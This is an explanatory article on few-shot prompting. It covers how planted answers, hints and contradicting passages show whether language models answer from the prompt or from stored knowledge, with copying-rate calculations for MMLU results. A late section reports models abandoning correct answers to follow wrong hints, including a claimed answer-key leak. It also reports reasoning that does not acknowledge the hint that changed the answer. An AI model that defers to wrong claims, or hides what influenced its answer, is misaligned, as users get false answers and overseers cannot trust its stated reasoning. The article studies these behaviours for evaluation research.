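# What few-shot examples reveal about whether a language model answers from its prompt or from stored knowledge

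## What a few-shot test is and where an answer can come from

A few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved examples of a task and then a new case to solve. Language models are programs that predict how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so when a prompt ends with a question and the word "Answer:", the most likely continuation is an answer. Developers use few-shot prompts to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Researchers also make the examples wrong, trivial or irrelevant and record how the score changes, to try to work out how much of the model's answer came from the prompt and how much from what it learned in training.

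The method took its present form in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Until then, developers who wanted a model for a particular task had usually fine-tuned one, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. They called this few-shot. A one-shot prompt held one example, and a zero-shot prompt held only an instruction. Researchers now call a prompt with k examples "k-shot" and each example, a question with its answer, a demonstration.

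Brown and colleagues named the whole process in-context learning, but a footnote in their paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. Much of the later work with altered demonstrations is an attempt to settle this question.

### A complete prompt and its score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a convenient example of a few-shot test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and built it from practice exams and other freely available sources. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and every question has four options. The test set in general use has 14,042 questions (the original paper gives 14,079). Each subject also has five questions set aside as demonstrations, which appear before every test question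 in that subject.

The prompt below follows MMLU's format. The questions are invented, and much easier than most of the real ones.

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about world history.

In which century was the year 1215?
(A) 13th (B) 12th (C) 14th (D) 11th
Answer: A

In which century was the year 1643?
(A) 18th (B) 16th (C) 15th (D) 17th
Answer: D

In which century was the year 1905?
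(A) 19th (B) 20th (C) 18th (D) 21st
Answer: B

In which century was the year 1066?
(A) 12th (B) 9th (C) 11th (D) 10th
Answer: C

In which century was the year 1492?
(A) 15th (B) 13th (C) 14th (D) 16th
Answer: A

In which century was the year 1789?
(A) 19th (B) 17th (C) 18th (D) 16th
Answer:
```

The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for the position after the last "Answer:". The scoring program compares the probabilities for A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything. If the model gives C a probability of 0.40, B 0.25 and the other two less, the answer is C, and it gets the same credit as a C at 0.99. The score is the percentage of questions on which the top letter is correct. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

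*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) calls this method symbol scoring and compares it with two alternatives. Hybrid scoring keeps the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring pairs the question with one option at a time, without listing the others, and picks the most likely pairing. Symbol scoring is the usual choice for MMLU, and it requires the small additional skill of connecting the right option with its letter.

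Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU for zero-shot and few-shot use because they wanted to measure knowledge from pretraining, a model's long first training on general text. The demonstrations are meant only to show the model what the task is, while the knowledge is meant to come from its weights. A given model's score may not divide up this way.

### Which models still get examples

How much a model needs the examples depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. It may well follow a bare question with another question, but after a run of solved examples it is likely to continue with an answer letter. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions, so a sentence saying what to do can often replace the examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that one common form of this training, using human feedback, particularly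 strengthens zero-shot ability. A reasoning model is further trained to work through a problem before it answers. The last two kinds overlap. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with one mode that answers directly and two that reason first.

Recent reports mostly follow this division. DeepSeek gives its base models five examples for MMLU, eight for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, 25 for the short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, and none for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For the finished models, its mathematics template contains the question and an instruction to reason step by step, with no examples. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) dropped MMLU from the base-model comparison but kept MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, still with five examples. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes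 an open model, uses such tests because a base model needs benchmarks that do not depend on following instructions. It gives five examples and takes the most likely letter, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

Tests of finished models increasingly take other forms. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* reports scores from single attempts through the public API with default settings. Many of the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* are long tasks done with software tools and graded by a rubric, another model or a check on the final state of a database. Letter-scored few-shot prompts are now used mainly in work on base models and in research.

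Even on MMLU, papers use different prompts, and two scores are comparable only if the prompts match. *MobileMoE* (2026) gives base and instruction-tuned models the same five examples, with reasoning switched off. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) runs 80 base models on all 14,042 questions with no examples. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) also uses no examples, but it starts the prompt with an instruction that casts the model as a helpful assistant.

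### Two sources for one answer

Suppose a model answers C, the 18th century, to the last question in the prompt above. It could have used in-context information, meaning anything in the prompt. The five demonstrations pair 1215 with the 13th century, 1643 with the 17th, and so on, and someone who had never heard of the convention could infer from them that the century is the first two digits plus one. Or the model could have used stored knowledge, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights; papers also call this parametric knowledge, or priors. Texts about the French Revolution repeatedly place 1789 in the 18th century, and a model trained on them could give the right answer without any demonstrations.

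The model can reach C by either route, so neither a correct answer nor a perfect score on a thousand questions of the same type shows which one it used.

Most real MMLU questions are less tidy than this. Five questions about history rarely contain the answer to a sixth, so a score far above 25% shows that the model drew many facts from its weights. The score doesn't show how much the demonstrations added, or in what way. They may have shown only that the answer should be a letter, or they may have indicated the subject or given a useful hint. The score also doesn't show whether the stored knowledge is of history or, through contamination, of the benchmark's own questions.

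Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw a related distinction between two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify a task it can already do, then does the task from stored knowledge. In task learning, it uses them to learn a link between inputs and answers that it did not already have. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, treat task recognition and task learning as separate abilities and follow both through a model's training.

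Pan and colleagues define task recognition by an equation. In words, it reads:

p(answer | test question, demonstrations as pairs) = p(answer | test question, list of the demonstrations' questions, list of their answers)

The left side is the probability of an answer when the model can use the pairing of questions with answers. The right side is the probability when the model has the same questions and answers but not the pairing. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference. For example, if the questions are years and the answers are ordinal numbers, the model can identify the task as "name the century" without the pairing and answer from its own knowledge of centuries. In task learning the two sides differ, because the model can learn a new link only from the pairs. When the labels (the answers attached to the demonstrations) are correct, as in an ordinary test, Pan and colleagues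 say that both processes operate at once.

The two distinctions do not quite match. A model that finds the test question earlier in its prompt and copies the answer is using in-context information, but it hasn't learned a general link between questions and answers. The border between recognition and learning is also not entirely firm. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that seems to learn a new link may be matching the pattern to some concept from its training, which could count as an advanced form of recognition.

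### Making the two sources disagree

A tester can tell the two sources apart by changing the prompt until they would produce different scores. The table shows such changes for the question about 1789. Each row gives a shortened version of the demonstrations, with the answers written out instead of their letters. The third column assumes a model that can find answers and patterns in its prompt but has no stored knowledge of centuries, and guesses when the prompt doesn't help. The last column assumes a model that knows the century of 1789 and ignores the demonstrations. The percentages are the expected scores over many questions of this kind.

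| Demonstrations | What the prompt contains before the test question | Score from the prompt alone | Score from stored knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (correct labels) | 1215: 13th. 1643: 17th. 1905: 20th. | 100% | 100% |
| Planted right answer | 1789: 18th. | 100% | 100% |
| Planted wrong answer | 1789: 16th. | 0% | 100% |
| Trivial | How many letters are in "cat"? Three. | 25% | 100% |
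| Out-of-domain | Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? Carbon dioxide. | 25% | 100% |
| Flipped labels | 1215: 12th. 1643: 16th. 1905: 19th. | 0% | 100% |

The planted, trivial and out-of-domain rows follow designs that Alzahrani and colleagues ran on MMLU. Labels are simplest to flip in a task with two possible answers, where the experimenter swaps "positive" and "negative" throughout. With more than two, any consistent wrong rule works. Here the examples place every year one century too early, so a model that follows the pattern will put 1789 in the 17th century.

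Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. As a rough description, let w be the share of questions on which a model goes by the prompt, P the score from the prompt alone and M the score from stored knowledge alone. Then:

score = w × P + (1 − w) × M

With gold demonstrations, P and M are both 100%, so the score is 100% whatever the value of w. With a planted wrong answer, P falls to 0% and the score becomes 1 − w. A score of 70% would then mean that the model followed the prompt on three questions in ten.

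In the table, planting the right answer can't show whether the model copied or recalled it, because the example assumes the model already knows the fact. Planting the right answer is useful on questions the model would otherwise miss. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 60% of a four-option multiple-choice benchmark and guesses blindly at the rest. Recall and guessing would give it 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%, while copying the planted answers would give it 100%.

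The other rows test the model in two ways. Trivial and out-of-domain demonstrations remove the relevant information from the prompt. If the score holds up, stored knowledge was enough to produce it, but the model may still have relied on the better demonstrations when it had them. Planted wrong answers and flipped labels put information in the prompt that contradicts the model's stored knowledge, so the score shows which of the two the model follows.

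The value of w may also depend on the prompt. A model might follow demonstrations only when they agree with its stored knowledge, or it might treat unusual labels as evidence that the user wants an unusual rule. In either case, a measurement made with altered demonstrations may not apply to the ordinary prompt, where the labels are correct.

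## Putting the test question itself in the prompt, with a right or a wrong answer

To plant an answer, the experimenter puts the test question itself in the prompt as a demonstration, with an answer attached, and then asks it again. With the invented question about 1789 and a wrong answer, a one-shot prompt looks like this:

```
In which century was the year 1789?
(A) 19th (B) 17th (C) 18th (D) 16th
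Answer: D

In which century was the year 1789?
(A) 19th (B) 17th (C) 18th (D) 16th
Answer:
```

A model that copies will answer D, and one that goes by stored knowledge will answer C.

### Eleven models on MMLU

Alzahrani and colleagues ran this test on MMLU with 11 open models from 2023, ranging from Microsoft's phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to Meta's Llama-2-70b (70 billion). The other models' names also give their size in billions of parameters, and "chat" or "Instruct" marks an instruction-tuned model. The researchers planted the right answer in some runs and a wrong one in others, using both one-example and five-example prompts. The table gives the scores in percent. Its last two columns are estimates of how often each model copied, calculated as explained below.

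| Model | Normal, 5 examples | Right answer, 1 example | Right answer, 5 examples | Wrong answer, 1 example | Wrong answer, 5 examples | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 56.8 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 33.6 | 13.9 | 75 | 82 |
| Yi-6B | 63.2 | 90.9 | 97.1 | 36.1 | 18.0 | 72 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 79 | 97 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.0 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 91 | 98 |
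| Llama-2-7b | 45.9 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 48 | 33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 47.2 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 16.2 | 28.1 | 40 | 62 |
| Llama-2-13b | 55.1 | 96.6 | 99.8 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 92 | over 99 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 53.5 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 31.5 | 26.3 | 51 | 84 |
| Yi-34B | 76.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 51 | 94 |
| Llama-2-70b | 68.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 26.3 | 21.5 | 69 | 97 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 63.2 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 26.3 | 37.2 | 41 | 83 |

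Mistral-7B scores 62.4% on the normal five-shot test, 99.0% when the examples include the test question with its right answer, and 13.2% when they include it with a wrong answer. The test questions and the model's weights are the same in all three runs.

Mistral-7B's score of 13.2% is below the 25% expected from random guessing. If the planted answer had only confused the model, its score would have fallen no further than about 25%. To score 13.2%, it needed information pointing away from the right option, and the planted answer is the obvious source. A score just under 25% is weaker evidence of this effect, because MMLU's correct letters are slightly uneven, and a model that answered A every time would score 22.9%. Llama-2-7b's 23.6% could come from such a habit. Six of the 11 models score below 22.9% with five examples.

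Even a very low score doesn't show by itself that a model copied instead of using stored knowledge. A model with no stored knowledge that copied the wrong answer half the time and guessed otherwise would score 12.5%. Only the comparison with its normal score shows that Mistral-7B missed questions it would otherwise have got right. A model can also copy often and still score above 25%. Yi-34B scores 37.4% with a wrong answer planted, less than half of its normal 76.4%.

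### From scores to copying rates

Two short formulas turn these scores into copying rates. Let a be the model's normal accuracy. Let c₁ be the rate at which it copies on questions it would normally get right, and c₂ the rate on questions it would normally miss. Then:

score with a wrong answer planted = a(1 − c₁)

score with a right answer planted = a + (1 − a)c₂

When the prompt contains a wrong answer to the test question, the model copies it on a share c₁ of the questions it would otherwise get right. When the prompt contains the right answer, the model keeps all its right answers and copies the planted one on a share c₂ of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. For Mistral-7B, the wrong-answer condition gives 13.2 = 62.4 × (1 − c₁), so c₁ is about 79%. The right-answer condition gives 99.0 = 62.4 + 37.6 × c₂, so c₂ is about 97%. For Yi-34B, 37.4 = 76.4 × (1 − c₁), so c₁ is about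 51%, and the right answer adds 22.1 points out of a possible 23.6, so c₂ is about 94%.

These are cases of the formula from the previous section, score = w × P + (1 − w) × M, with M set to the model's normal accuracy and a separate w for each kind of question. A single w would not fit the results. If Mistral-7B copied 79% of the time on every question, planting the right answer would raise its accuracy to 92%, but it reached 99%.

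The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- Apart from copying, the model would get the same questions right as in the normal test, although the planted question has changed the prompt.
- A planted wrong answer never turns a miss into a right answer. If it did so on 10% of the questions Mistral-7B normally misses, c₁ would be 85% instead of 79%.
- A planted right answer never makes the model lose a question it would have got right. If it did, the true c₂ would be higher.
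- Every right answer that the model loses goes to the planted option. The published scores don't record which wrong letter the model chose.

The last assumption matters because Alzahrani and colleagues raise, but do not settle, another possible explanation. The model might pick up a pattern of incorrect answers and give wrong answers of its own, which would lower the score without any copying. But that could not produce a 99% score when the planted answer is right, so these models are at least able to copy, and most do so readily.

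Some of the right answers in a are also lucky guesses, which a model can drop without overriding any stored knowledge. Suppose Mistral-7B either has an answer stored or guesses evenly among the four options. Its score of 62.4% then consists of about 50% from stored knowledge and another 12% from lucky guesses. If the planted answer makes it drop every lucky guess, the 13.2% it still gets right comes entirely from stored knowledge, and it has still abandoned about 73% of its stored answers. The same calculation gives 45% for Yi-34B. Guessing therefore accounts for only a small part of c₁.

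In 10 of the 11 models c₂ is higher than c₁, so these models copy more on questions they would otherwise miss. Stored knowledge may reduce copying on the questions they would get right, but the gap could also arise because the planted answers in the c₂ run are true. A model may give a true answer a fairly high probability even when it would not have chosen it. The exception to the pattern is Llama-2-7b, which reaches only 64% with the right answer in the prompt. This model strongly favors particular letters. In a separate zero-shot run, it scored 66% when every correct answer was A and 23% when every correct answer was D.

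An earlier experiment shows that the gap can go the other way. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) put a copy of the test item among the demonstrations in a two-label task, judging whether a customer review is positive or negative. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J gave the planted label 91% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94% and 82%. GPT-J's ordinary score on these reviews was about 84%, so the formulas give a c₁ of roughly 69% and a c₂ of about 41%. The scoring method also differed from MMLU's, because it compared how probable the review was after each label instead of how probable each label was after the review.

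Lyu and colleagues named this the copying effect and found that it also occurs when the planted item is only similar to the test question. In one of their examples, a review calls a music player cool but not worth its price, and one demonstration says that the player is not worth any price. The model labels the test review "great" or "terrible" depending on which label that demonstration carries. A wrong label on a question very similar to the test question can therefore have some of the effect of a planted answer. Wrong labels on unrelated questions, which a later section covers, often have much less effect.

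### Model size and the number of examples

When the prompt contains a wrong answer, every model, whatever its size, loses at least 40% of the answers it normally gets right. But Yi-34B and Llama-2-70b-chat both still score 37%, well above chance, and keep about half or more of their normal right answers. Alzahrani and colleagues' conclusion that all the models are unable to reason correctly in this condition is therefore too strong.

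They also compared the drops in accuracy across model sizes, because earlier work had found that larger models follow the prompt more and smaller ones rely more on what they learned in training. They found no conclusive effect. The copying rates lead to the same conclusion, and they are a fairer comparison because a model with a higher normal score has more points to lose. The four models with 7 billion parameters have c₁ values of 40%, 48%, 79% and 91%, nearly the full range of the table. As size increases, c₁ rises from 48% to 92% and then drops to 69% in the Llama-2 base models, and falls from 72% to 51% in the Yi pair. Eleven models from four families are too few to rule out an effect of size, but any such effect is smaller than the differences between models of the same size.

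Instruction tuning has no consistent effect either. Each Llama-2 chat model has a lower c₁ than the base model of the same size, while Mistral-7B-Instruct has a higher c₁ than Mistral-7B.

When the planted answer is wrong, five examples usually mislead a model more than one does. Phi-2, for instance, falls from 33.6% with one example to 13.9% with five. Llama-2-7b-chat, Yi-34B and Llama-2-70b-chat score higher with five. When the planted answer is right, these three score lower with five examples than with one, although Yi-34B changes by less than one point, and the other eight models score higher. Extra examples therefore seem to strengthen copying in eight models and weaken it in three, whether or not the planted answer is correct.

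The reason is hard to establish because Alzahrani and colleagues do not say what the other four examples were. If they were the subject's usual demonstrations, they may have shown the model that answers in this prompt are reliable, or they may have put distance between the planted question and the test question. If they were further copies of the planted pair, the model saw the wrong answer five times. The one-shot scores are easier to interpret because they involve no other examples, but there is no normal one-shot score to compare them with.

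A planted wrong answer also changes the ranking of the models. Of the 55 pairs of models, 23 swap places between the normal five-shot test and the planted-answer test. Rank agreement is 0.58, where 1 means an unchanged order and 0.5 means no relation. The paper reports this as 0.164, which is Kendall's tau before rescaling. The new order is a poor measure of ability. For example, Llama-2-7b now scores higher than Llama-2-13b, partly because it is worse at copying.

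### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

Related experiments give the model a passage that states or argues for a wrong answer. This is closer to ordinary use, where a model often answers from a document or search result.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, collected 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, and paired them with 920 sets of two web documents that take opposite sides. They asked each question with no document, with the correct one, with the incorrect one, and with both. They then defined two failure rates:

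over-reliance on parametric knowledge = P(wrong with the correct document | wrong with no document)

vulnerability to misleading context = P(wrong with the incorrect document | right with no document)

Vulnerability corresponds to c₁, and over-reliance to 1 − c₂. Zhang and colleagues measure these rates by following each question from one prompt to another, instead of inferring them from total scores. They report a vulnerability of 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training. (Their counts of changed answers imply slightly lower rates, about 52% and 29%.) Over-reliance was 66.5% and 38.3%, respectively. The medical model was better both at accepting correct documents and at resisting incorrect ones.

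Their results also show that the copying formulas can fail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.9% with no document and only 70.0% with the correct one, so the formula for c₂ would give a negative number. The model changed from right to wrong on 15.3% of the cases even though the document supported the right answer. The documents average more than 2,000 words, and a model can misread them or lose track of what they say. A planted letter is much harder to misread, and scores near 99% in most of the MMLU runs leave little room for such losses.

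A single contradicting sentence can have a much stronger effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a statement giving a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about things like who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. The models could not have answered many of these questions anyway, since even GPT-5.5 got only 62% right with no statement. In a variant, the prompt also reminded the model of its earlier answer. On the questions that each model had first got right, GPT-5.5 still followed the false statement 98% of the time, Claude 93% and Llama 4 Maverick 57%.

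Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies of such conflicts disagreed because they had put models in three different situations:

- **A document alone.** The model sees one passage and a question. How coherent the passage is matters most. One earlier study swapped names in existing passages, which left other details pointing to the original answer, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Another used fluent, purpose-written passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time.
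- **A document against an answer already given.** The model first answers from its own knowledge and sees the contradiction in the next turn of the conversation. How well it knows the fact now matters. Claude switched on 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones.
- **An instruction about which source to use.** The prompt tells the model to answer only from the document or only from its own knowledge. This had the largest effect of all.

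Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of instructions with 100 questions, keeping the false statement in the prompt each time. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

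These invented conflicts may not represent real documents well. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. Augenstein's group also found that a false passage overrides a model's stored knowledge more easily when the fact never changes than when it changes over time, and that this distinction predicts resistance better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered and the frequency of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not, and suggests that the results differ because of the datasets, since directors and authors rarely change. If Augenstein's result carries over to exam questions, models should be easy to mislead on MMLU, because most of its answers are settled facts.

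### Hinted answers in models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have directly repeated the planted-answer experiment, which includes the test question as a solved example, on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiments add a sentence that attributes an answer to someone. They test how much weight the model gives to a claim, whereas a solved example presents the answer as correct.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models questions from MMLU-Pro and a version of it in Indian languages, and told them, for example, that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. An answer counted as a switch only if the model picked the right option without the hint and the named wrong option with it. This measures c₁ directly, without the assumption about where lost answers go. The models answered immediately, with any reasoning mode off.

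When the prompt attributed a wrong option to an expert, the models changed their answers on 41% of the questions they had first got right. GPT-5.4 switched on 17%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B on 37%, and Gemma 4 31B on 66%. When the prompt attributed the same option to most people who had seen the question, the overall rate was 12.5%. Rates in English, which ranged from 4% to 15% across four kinds of source, were lower than in most of the other languages.

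These results allow a check on the formula for c₁. A harmless filler sentence left accuracy at 49.9%, and the wrong expert hint lowered it to 30.0%. From these scores, the formula gives a copying rate of 40%, close to the 41% that Ravikiran and Vohra counted. For the majority hint it gives 11%, against a count of 12.5%. So total scores can give a good estimate of switching, at least with short hints. A correct expert hint raised accuracy to 84.9%, which implies a c₂ of about 70%, higher than c₁, as in most of the 2023 models.

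Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often the filler sentence alone changed a right answer to the same wrong option. Some switching may be ordinary instability, so a rate of a few percent means little, but 41% is too high for instability to explain most of the switching.

Models that reason before answering also follow hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each question appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen this answer before, and another said someone had obtained it by unauthorised access to the answer key. Averaged over the hints, the share of answers that moved to the wrong option ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, with DeepSeek-R1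 at 41%.

Young's rates include questions that the model had first answered wrongly in some other way, so they are not quite c₁, but they do set a minimum for it. Qwen3.5-27B got about 85% right without hints, so at most 15 points of its 45 can come from earlier mistakes. At least 30 points must then come from right answers that it changed, which is at least about a third of all its right answers (ignoring replies with no readable answer). Reasoning did not prevent wrong answers in the prompt from changing this model's answers, but the experiment did not compare it with the same model answering immediately.

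The supposed leak from the answer key changed 54% of answers, while the claim about the model's own earlier choice changed 11%. A leaked key would normally be correct, so at least part of this difference seems to reflect how reliable each hint would be as evidence. Another model, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 70% of the cases where the answer changed, with a range from 40% to 90% across models.

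When the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the hint's influence may build up slowly. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied such cases on MMLU by taking the opening sentences of a chain of reasoning written with a hint, placing them after the same question without the hint, and letting the model continue. The more sentences were transplanted, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when a hint was present. A hint can thus change which facts the model recalls and whether it checks them, so for a reasoning model, the line between using the prompt and using stored knowledge is less clear than the two copying rates suggest.

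### Copying as obedience

One objection to the whole method is that a model that copies a planted answer may only be following the prompt. A few-shot prompt presents its examples as correct, and a document that contains the same question twice normally gives the same answer both times. A base model can therefore reasonably predict that the planted letter will be repeated, even if its weights store the right answer. On this view, Mistral-7B's c₁ of 79% shows which source the model prioritizes but doesn't measure what knowledge it has stored.

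Jeripity Venkata's test of instructions is the best evidence for this. With the same false sentence in the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer every time when told to use the document and 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, so the sentence had not erased or blocked what the model knew. *HealthContradict* also changed the instructions between conditions. Zhang and colleagues told the model to use its parametric knowledge when there was no document and to use the document when there was one. A model that answered wrongly from an incorrect document was therefore following its instructions, but the paper counts this as vulnerability.

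Deferring can also be reasonable. In some prompts, Ravikiran and Vohra said that the source of the wrong answer was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma 4 switched away from 1% of its right answers when the stated reliability was 20%, and from 59% when it was 90%. On its own, it had answered only 59% of the questions correctly, so following a source that really was right 90% of the time would have raised its score. Qwen3-32B switched away from 26% to 28% of its right answers whatever the stated reliability, which is harder to defend.

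But obedience to the prompt doesn't fully explain the copying, which also depends on how well a model has learned the fact. Claude abandoned correct answers about obscure facts more often than about famous ones. In Ravikiran and Vohra's English questions, models switched on 7% of the questions that the other three models all got right and on 28% of those that the others all missed, although the second figure is uncertain. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also gave the false answer at least half the time even when instructed not to rely on it. Obedience can't explain this, but they may have lacked the fact or been poor at following that instruction.

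Copying rates therefore depend on both a model's stored knowledge and how strongly it follows the prompt, and a single planted-answer score can't separate the two. Mistral-7B's 13.2% accuracy with a wrong answer planted is best read as a minimum for its stored knowledge, since the 49 points it lost are not evidence of missing knowledge. Its 99.0% with the right answer planted is even less informative about knowledge, since copying alone could produce it. Running the experiment with and without an instruction to ignore the examples, as Jeripity Venkata did for contradicting sentences, would show how much of the copying the instruction prevents.

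## Trivial and out-of-domain examples

Instead of planting an answer, an experimenter can take the relevant material out of the prompt. Trivial examples are so easy that they convey only the format of the task. Out-of-domain examples are real questions from another subject, so they keep the format and the usual difficulty but lose the subject matter. Before the question about 1789, the first demonstration below would be trivial and the second out-of-domain:

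```
Which of these words begins with the letter B?
(A) apple (B) bread (C) chair (D) river
Answer: B

Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?
(A) nitrogen (B) oxygen (C) helium (D) carbon dioxide
Answer: D
```

Neither has anything to do with centuries, so any fall in the score shows how much the history questions were worth.

### Examples that carry only the format

Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of a format-only example in *AlexaTM 20B*, which describes a multilingual Amazon model with 20 billion parameters. They tested the model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and on SQuADv2, which asks questions about short passages. They found that one or two dummy examples helped the model answer in the right form on most of these tasks. The dummy questions included "Is the context written in English?" and "What is the first word in the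 context?" They still called the results zero-shot because such questions contain no information about the real task.

Results on WiC, a SuperGLUE task, suggest how much format can matter. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 0% zero-shot, although guessing would give about 50%, so its answers were most likely not in a form the scoring accepted. AlexaTM scored 53%, hardly better than guessing.

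Alzahrani and colleagues applied the idea to MMLU. They used GPT-4 to write three sets of five multiple-choice questions "designed to be answered by any chatbot", and checked that the models could answer them. Most of the questions were about language or the text of the question itself. They then used each set in place of the normal five demonstrations.

Showing the models the format with five trivial examples usually lowered their scores slightly compared with zero-shot. Across 11 models and three sets, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.7, and 26 of the 33 were losses.

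This is less surprising given that MMLU's zero-shot prompt already has the same layout, and that symbol scoring compares only the four answer letters. A model cannot lose points by replying in the wrong form, the way GPT-3 probably did on WiC, so it has little left to learn from trivial examples.

Llama-2-7b is the exception, gaining from all three sets by an average of 1.8 points. It seems to have had more to learn about lettered options. Alzahrani and colleagues compared cloze scoring with symbol scoring, which lists the options with letters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Symbol scoring raised the zero-shot scores of the other ten models by 13 to 29 points but lowered Llama-2-7b's by 4.

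### Questions from another subject

For the out-of-domain test, Alzahrani and colleagues took the five demonstrations from other MMLU subjects, excluding closely related ones. A high-school mathematics question, for example, never followed college mathematics examples. They ran the test twice, with different opening wording. In the first run, the models scored 0.3 to 2.8 points below their normal five-shot results.

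These are small losses. Mistral-7B lost the most, falling from 62.4% to 59.6%. With no example from the right subject, it still kept about 93% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The other base models kept between 91% and 96%. Subject-matched examples therefore contribute very little to a normal MMLU score, and the weights are the only other place the facts could come from.

The few points that the examples do add can be divided further. The share of the five-shot gain that survives a change of subject is:

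share kept = (out-of-domain score − zero-shot score) / (five-shot score − zero-shot score)

A share of 100% would mean that exam questions from any subject work as well as those from the right subject, and a share of 0% would mean that questions from other subjects are no better than none. The table shows the calculation for the seven base models. The trivial column averages the three sets, the out-of-domain column comes from the first run, and the last two columns give the share kept in each run.

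| Base model | Zero-shot | Trivial | Out-of-domain | Normal five-shot | Share kept, run 1 | Share kept, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 54.47 | 53.54 | 54.94 | 56.77 | 20% | 34% |
| Yi-6B | 61.12 | 60.28 | 61.51 | 63.23 | 18% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.56 | 59.04 | 59.56 | 62.36 | 0% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 41.81 | 43.59 | 44.10 | 45.88 | 56% | 57% |
| Llama-2-13b | 52.08 | 52.16 | 52.61 | 55.06 | 18% | 28% |
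| Yi-34B | 73.38 | 72.58 | 73.89 | 76.39 | 17% | 8% |
| Llama-2-70b | 65.44 | 65.27 | 66.26 | 68.78 | 25% | 19% |
| Average | 58.27 | 58.07 | 58.98 | 61.21 | 22% | 22% |

Alzahrani and colleagues write that models without fine-tuning score halfway between their zero-shot and five-shot results, and conclude that these models use the examples for both formatting and domain knowledge. Only Llama-2-7b fits that description. On average, the models gain 22% of the difference between the two scores, or 16% if Llama-2-7b is excluded. The conclusion that the examples do more than show the format still holds, but the subject of the examples accounts for much more of the gain than "halfway" implies.

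The figures for single models are rough, because each is one small difference divided by another. If changing the examples altered whether the answer was right on one question in ten, the difference between two scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions would have a standard error of about 0.27 points. Yi-34B's 17% is based on a difference of 0.51 points, so its standard error would be about 9 percentage points. Changing the opening wording moved Yi-6B from 18% to 1% and phi-2 from 20% to 34%, although the average hardly changed.

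On average, trivial examples lower the base models' scores by 0.2 points compared with no examples, while exam questions from other subjects raise them by 0.7 and questions from the right subject raise them by 2.9.

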